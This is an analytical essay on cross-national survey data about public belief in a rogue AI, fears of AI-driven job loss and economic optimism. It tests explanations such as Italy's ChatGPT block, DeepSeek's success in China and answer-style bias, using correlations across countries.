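Belief in a rogue AI rose by 7 points in Italy between 2022 and 2023, the same as the average for non-English-speaking countries. Italy's AI risk score in the Munich index rose by 9 points, close to the 8-point average for non-English-speaking countries excluding China. Neither tracker provides evidence that the block made Italians more afraid of catastrophe than people in other non-English-speaking countries.

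Italy's block on ChatGPT may have briefly made Italians more uneasy about AI products. Nervousness rose by 24 points in Italy, more than in any other country surveyed, and Ipsos took the second reading about a month after ChatGPT returned. But nervousness also rose by 20 points in France, which had no block. With about 1,000 people in each sample, the 4-point gap could easily be noise.

The share of Italians expecting a rogue AI rose by another 6 points between autumn 2023 and autumn 2024, while it stayed level in France and fell by 2 points in Spain. Over the same year, the share of Italians expecting AI to create many jobs fell by 7 points, the share expecting it to eliminate many jobs rose by 5, and the share expecting a stronger world economy fell by 6 (Ipsos). The timing of this second rise fits growing economic pessimism better than it fits the block.

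### DeepSeek in China

In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a model that rivaled the best American ones and, by the company's account, cost far less to train. If national success makes AI seem less threatening, Chinese worry should have fallen afterwards. China's AI risk score fell that year, but only about 2 points more than its scores for other risks, so DeepSeek or national pride can explain little of the drop.

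No other tracker can confirm even that small effect, because Ipsos left China out of its autumn 2025 predictions survey and Pew's 25-country survey didn't cover it either.

Chinese optimism also came before DeepSeek's success. In autumn 2024, 77% of Chinese respondents expected AI to create many jobs in their country the following year, the highest share in any country surveyed, and 79% expected a stronger world economy. The share expecting AI to eliminate many jobs had fallen by 6 points in a year. Pride in DeepSeek may have reduced Chinese worry in 2025, but Chinese respondents were already very hopeful about AI.

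### Hopeful countries often expect a rogue AI

Economic expectations may be related to worry about AI in two ways. People in countries with high economic hopes may worry less than people in gloomier countries, or worry may rise within a country when people there become less hopeful. Either could be true without the other.

Ipsos's autumn 2024 survey covers jobs, the economy and rogue AI in the same 33 countries, and every question is about the coming year. The table shows ten of the countries.

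| Country | AI will create many jobs | AI will cost many jobs | Rogue AI | Asteroid impact | Rogue AI minus asteroid | Cure for cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 77 | 64 | 32 | 17 | 15 | 56 |
| Indonesia | 74 | 85 | 54 | 48 | 6 | 84 |
| Malaysia | 65 | 73 | 64 | 45 | 19 | 72 |
| India | 58 | 59 | 53 | 51 | 2 | 59 |
| Brazil | 46 | 68 | 39 | 21 | 18 | 46 |
| South Korea | 37 | 62 | 35 | 16 | 19 | 50 |
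| France | 33 | 65 | 35 | 15 | 20 | 29 |
| Japan | 33 | 42 | 21 | 9 | 12 | 33 |
| Italy | 30 | 65 | 35 | 16 | 19 | 34 |
| Hungary | 24 | 58 | 17 | 9 | 8 | 20 |
| *Average of 33* | 43 | 65 | 35 | 21 | 14 | 40 |

(Ipsos's summary says that 65% of Japanese expected job losses, but that is the average for all countries. The country chart shows 42% for Japan, the lowest figure.)

Chinese respondents were hopeful about jobs and slightly less likely than average to expect a rogue AI, which fits the claim that hopeful people worry less. Indonesia and Hungary contradict it. Indonesians were almost as hopeful about jobs as the Chinese, but more than half expected a rogue AI. Hungarians were the least hopeful about jobs and also the least likely to expect a rogue AI.

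Most countries are more like Indonesia and Hungary than like China. Across the 33 countries, the share expecting a rogue AI correlates at 0.70 with the share expecting AI to create many jobs, and at 0.57 with hope for the world economy. If hope reduced worry, both correlations should be negative.

### A habit of answering "likely"

People in some countries may simply be more inclined to call things likely. Acquiescence, the tendency to agree with whatever an interviewer suggests, could produce both high hopes and high fears.

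The question about cancer is a useful check because expecting a cure is no reason to fear AI. In autumn 2024, 84% of Indonesians thought a cure for cancer was likely in 2025, compared with 18% of Britons. Across the 33 countries, the share of people expecting a cure correlates at 0.80 with the share expecting a rogue AI. People might expect both because they think technology is advancing very fast, but that wouldn't explain why the asteroid and rogue-AI answers correlate at 0.92.

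Hopes about AI and jobs correlate at 0.70 with fear of a rogue AI, but at −0.04 once the asteroid answers are subtracted from the rogue-AI answers. The apparent link therefore comes mostly from how people answer survey questions, and nothing suggests that these hopes make people less afraid of a rogue AI.

By contrast, hope for the world economy has a correlation of −0.44 with belief in a rogue AI after the same subtraction. This is statistically significant and fits the claim about hopeful countries. But much of the correlation comes from India, Indonesia and the Philippines, where nearly as many people expected an asteroid as a rogue AI. Without those three countries, it is −0.18, too weak to distinguish from zero.

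Indonesians and Malaysians seem readier than other people to call future events likely, whether good or bad. They don't simply agree with everything, since only 54% of Indonesians and 55% of Malaysians agreed that 2024 had been a bad year for their country, well below the average of 65%.

The way pollsters ask about jobs also changes which countries look worried. Ipsos asks separately whether AI will create many jobs and whether it will eliminate many. In Indonesia, 74% answered "likely" to the first question and 85% to the second, so at least 59% gave both answers, which are compatible because AI could do both. Pew instead makes people choose between more jobs and fewer.

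Pew's survey covered 37 countries, as Lippert (2026) reports in *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth*. People in high-income countries were more likely to expect fewer jobs than people in middle-income ones, according to Southern's *More People Expect AI To Cut Jobs Than Add Them, Pew Finds* (2026). In 2024, however, Ipsos's highest figures for expected job losses were in Indonesia, the Philippines and Colombia. Americans were the third most pessimistic public in Pew's survey, with 71% expecting fewer jobs, according to TechSpot's *Most of the world expects AI to shrink the job market* (2026), but they tied for tenth of 30 in Ipsos's autumn 2025 survey. Pew asked Americans about the next 20 years and Ipsos asked about the next year, so the surveys differ in time frame as well as format.

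### Did worry rise when hopes fell?

Comparing changes avoids most of this problem, because a national habit of answering "likely" shouldn't vary much from year to year. The averages over time don't support the idea that falling economic hopes caused the rise in worry.

| Autumn | World economy will be stronger next year | Rogue AI likely | AI will cost many jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 61% | 27% | n/a |
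| 2022 | 46% | 27% | n/a |
| 2023 | 50% | 35% | 64% |
| 2024 | 51% | 35% | 65% |
| 2025 | 49% | n/a | 67% |

Hope for the world economy fell by 15 points in 2022, a year of high inflation and war in Ukraine, but belief in a rogue AI didn't change. The next year, hope recovered a little and belief in a rogue AI rose sharply.

Economic pessimism might still have made people easier to frighten once ChatGPT and the warnings appeared. If so, belief in a rogue AI should have risen most in 2023 in countries with the least hope for the economy. Across 31 countries, hope in autumn 2023 has a weak negative correlation (−0.28) with the rise in belief over the previous year. That correlation comes from India, Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, hopeful countries where belief was already above 40% in 2022 and had less room to rise. Without them, it is +0.08.

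The clearest test compares changes in the same countries over the same year. Ipsos reports changes from 2023 to 2024 for 32 countries on all the relevant questions. With 32 countries, a correlation must be above about 0.35 or below about -0.35 to be statistically significant.

| Change in the share expecting | Sign if falling hopes raise worry | Correlation with rogue-AI change | Same, minus asteroid change |
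|---|---|---|---|
| A stronger world economy | Negative | +0.08 | −0.18 |
| AI to create many jobs | Negative | +0.07 | +0.12 |
| AI to cost many jobs | Positive | +0.38 | +0.24 |

Only the correlation with job losses is significant, and it depends on China. Without China, where both figures fell, it drops to 0.24.

Economic hope and expectation of a rogue AI are only loosely connected in individual countries. In Canada, hope for the world economy rose by 7 points and expectation of a rogue AI fell by 6, which fits the argument. But in Malaysia and Peru, hope rose by 11 and 9 points while expectation of a rogue AI rose by 6 and 7. In Hungary, hope fell by 11 points and expectation of a rogue AI also fell slightly.

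Average belief in a rogue AI stayed level that year, so the test can't rule out that economic conditions mattered more in 2023. Still, a strong effect should have been at least slightly visible in countries where economic expectations changed by 10 points or more.

### Attitudes toward the status quo

Ipsos argues that people's existing attitudes toward the status quo shape how excited or nervous they are about AI. Even if that is right, those attitudes may not explain concern about catastrophe.

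The predictions survey has no question about excitement, but the share expecting AI to create many jobs is a reasonable substitute. In autumn 2024 that share correlated at 0.74 with hope for the world economy, so people's general outlook and their hopes for AI are related, though the habit of answering "likely" probably inflates the figure. The share calling 2024 a bad year for their country was more weakly correlated with expecting AI to create many jobs, at −0.36, or −0.18 without China.

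The correlation between expecting a rogue AI and calling 2024 a bad year for one's country was −0.03. South Koreans were the most likely to call it a bad year, at 84%, and the Chinese were the least likely, at 34%. Yet similar shares expected a rogue AI, at 35% of South Koreans and 32% of Chinese people. The argument therefore fails this test as an explanation of fear of catastrophe.

Economic pessimism doesn't explain general concern about AI very well either. South Koreans and Italians were similarly pessimistic in late 2024, when 30% and 34% expected a stronger world economy. A few months later, Pew found that about half of Italians were more concerned than excited about AI, three times the South Korean share.

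Attitudes to AI in the English-speaking countries are also hard to explain by economic outlook. Americans were slightly more hopeful than average about the world economy in late 2024, yet they were among the most negative about AI in Pew's survey. In Ipsos polling, majorities of Americans are pessimistic about AI's effect on the job market and on disinformation. In YouGov's poll of nine Western countries, people in the four English-speaking countries were consistently more likely to be negative about AI than Western Europeans. A shared culture or shared news might explain this pattern better.

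People can be hopeful about AI in general and gloomy about its effect on jobs. In a Gallup survey of 37 countries, optimism about AI outweighed concern overall, despite high levels of worry in Western countries (Diego-Rosell, 2026, *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use*). Positive feelings were more common than negative ones in 34 of the 37 (Chalfant, 2026, *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*). Pew had published its gloomy findings about jobs only five days earlier.

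### A rise in job fears among English speakers

Between autumn 2024 and autumn 2025, the expectation that AI will eliminate many jobs rose far more in English-speaking countries than elsewhere. According to Ipsos, the share of people who expect this rose by 9 percentage points in both Britain and Ireland, 8 in the United States, 6 in Australia and 4 in Canada. The average rise was 7.2 points in those five countries and 0.9 points in the 22 surveyed countries where English isn't an official language. The gap of 6.3 points is more than four times its standard error.

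Over the same period, the share of people expecting a stronger world economy fell by an average of 9.6 points in the five Anglophone countries and rose by 2.2 points in the 22 others. Across all 30 countries surveyed, changes in economic hope and in job fears had a correlation of −0.36, right at the threshold for significance, so worry about jobs seems to rise somewhat when economic hopes fall.

This gap opened more than two years after the 2023 statements, so English-speaking countries can diverge from the rest without a new warning about extinction. The larger Anglophone rise in the Munich AI risk score in 2023 might also have had an economic cause. But people in English-speaking countries read much of the same news about AI and layoffs, so the 2025 gap could itself have come from worry spread by English-language news.

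In the United States, more people now expect job losses from AI, but general concern about AI has barely changed. The share of Americans who expect AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years rose from 64% in 2024 to 71% in June 2026, according to TechSpot's report on Pew's surveys. Over the same period, the share who are more concerned than excited about AI went from 51% to 52% (Pew Research Center, 2026).

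That concern had jumped earlier, from 38% in mid-December 2022 to 52% in early August 2023. ChatGPT had been out for two weeks by the first survey, so its release alone had not yet moved opinion much. Concern rose as more people tried it and as GPT-4 and both warnings made news.

### Awareness, young people and loss of control

Local conditions also affect how much people hear about AI. For its 2025 report, Pew surveyed 28,333 adults outside the United States between January and April, by phone or face to face in nearly every country, so its samples include people whom Ipsos's online panels miss. Across the 25 countries, a median of 34% had heard or read a lot about AI and 14% had heard nothing. About half of adults in Japan, Germany, France and the United States had heard a lot, compared with 14% in India and 12% in Kenya. Two years after the open letter, most Indians probably knew little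 about the debate over AI or about the letter itself.

Awareness of AI rises strongly with national income, but concern does not consistently rise with it. Across countries, a median of 34% were more concerned than excited, 42% felt both equally and 16% were more excited. Concern was highest, at about half of people, in the United States, Italy, Australia, Brazil and Greece, which vary in language and income. Within countries, people with less education had generally heard less about AI and were more concerned. People who were online almost constantly had heard more and were more likely to be excited. These patterns suggest that hearing about AI is not enough to frighten people, although enthusiasts also seek out AI news.

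Melbourne Business School's *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI* reports that people in emerging economies trust and accept AI more than people in rich ones, even after allowing for age and education. India and China are among the six countries where this pattern is strongest. Trust in AI evidently doesn't stop people from expecting it to go wrong, since many Indians told Ipsos that a rogue AI was likely.

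Young people in India and China differ sharply in how seriously they take the dangers of AI. GlobeScan's *Global Divide in AI Sentiment* is based on an online survey of 31,960 people in 33 markets in July and August 2025. Respondents rated the seriousness of a list of possible global problems, including "the dangers of artificial intelligence". Among Gen Z, 40% in both India and the United States called these dangers "very serious", compared with 13% in both China and Italy and 12% in Japan.

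The low Chinese figure came half a year after DeepSeek's release, but GlobeScan gives no earlier figure for comparison. Italy and Japan, which had no similar success, were equally unworried. Across the 25 countries that Ipsos also surveyed in 2024, those more hopeful about the world economy again tended to be more worried in GlobeScan's survey (a correlation of +0.43). GlobeScan didn't say which dangers it meant, so a young American worried about finding a first job could give the same answer as one worried about extinction.

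A 2026 poll of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, by the British research firm Public First, covers loss of control more directly. Just over a third ranked AI development among their top concerns for the next five years, ahead of immigration and energy security. *AI becomes a top global concern*, by Zhang and Johnson, lists job losses, loss of human control over advanced AI and misuse among the most common fears. Many respondents described AI that "takes control". Fear of runaway AI therefore exists alongside economic fear, as a separate fear. But the published summary doesn't break this fear down by country, and the poll has no earlier round for comparison.

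The poll supports a link between lower development and greater optimism about AI. Americans and Canadians were the most negative on balance about how AI would affect society, followed by the French, British and Germans. Nigerians were the most positive, followed by people in Vietnam, India and Brazil.

Differences between countries are small compared with differences between people in the same country. Bautista and colleagues found that the country people live in accounted for only 5% to 7% of the variation in attitudes toward job losses, driverless cars and robotic surgery. A similar figure for belief in a rogue AI comes from dividing the variance of the country shares by the total variance:

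Var(pᵢ) / (p̄(1 − p̄)) = 0.101² / (0.35 × 0.65) = 4.5%

Here pᵢ is the share of people in country *i* who thought a rogue AI was likely in autumn 2024, p̄ is the average of those shares, and 0.101 is their standard deviation. Fully explaining the national differences in 2024 would still leave more than 95% of the variation among individuals unexplained.

In a YouGov survey, more than 11,000 adults in eight European countries said how they think generative AI will affect their job security. University of Exeter's *Consistent social divides across Europe about perceptions of AI and job security* reports that the social divides in opinion were also remarkably similar in all eight countries, including Italy, Germany, Hungary and the United Kingdom, although their economies differ considerably.
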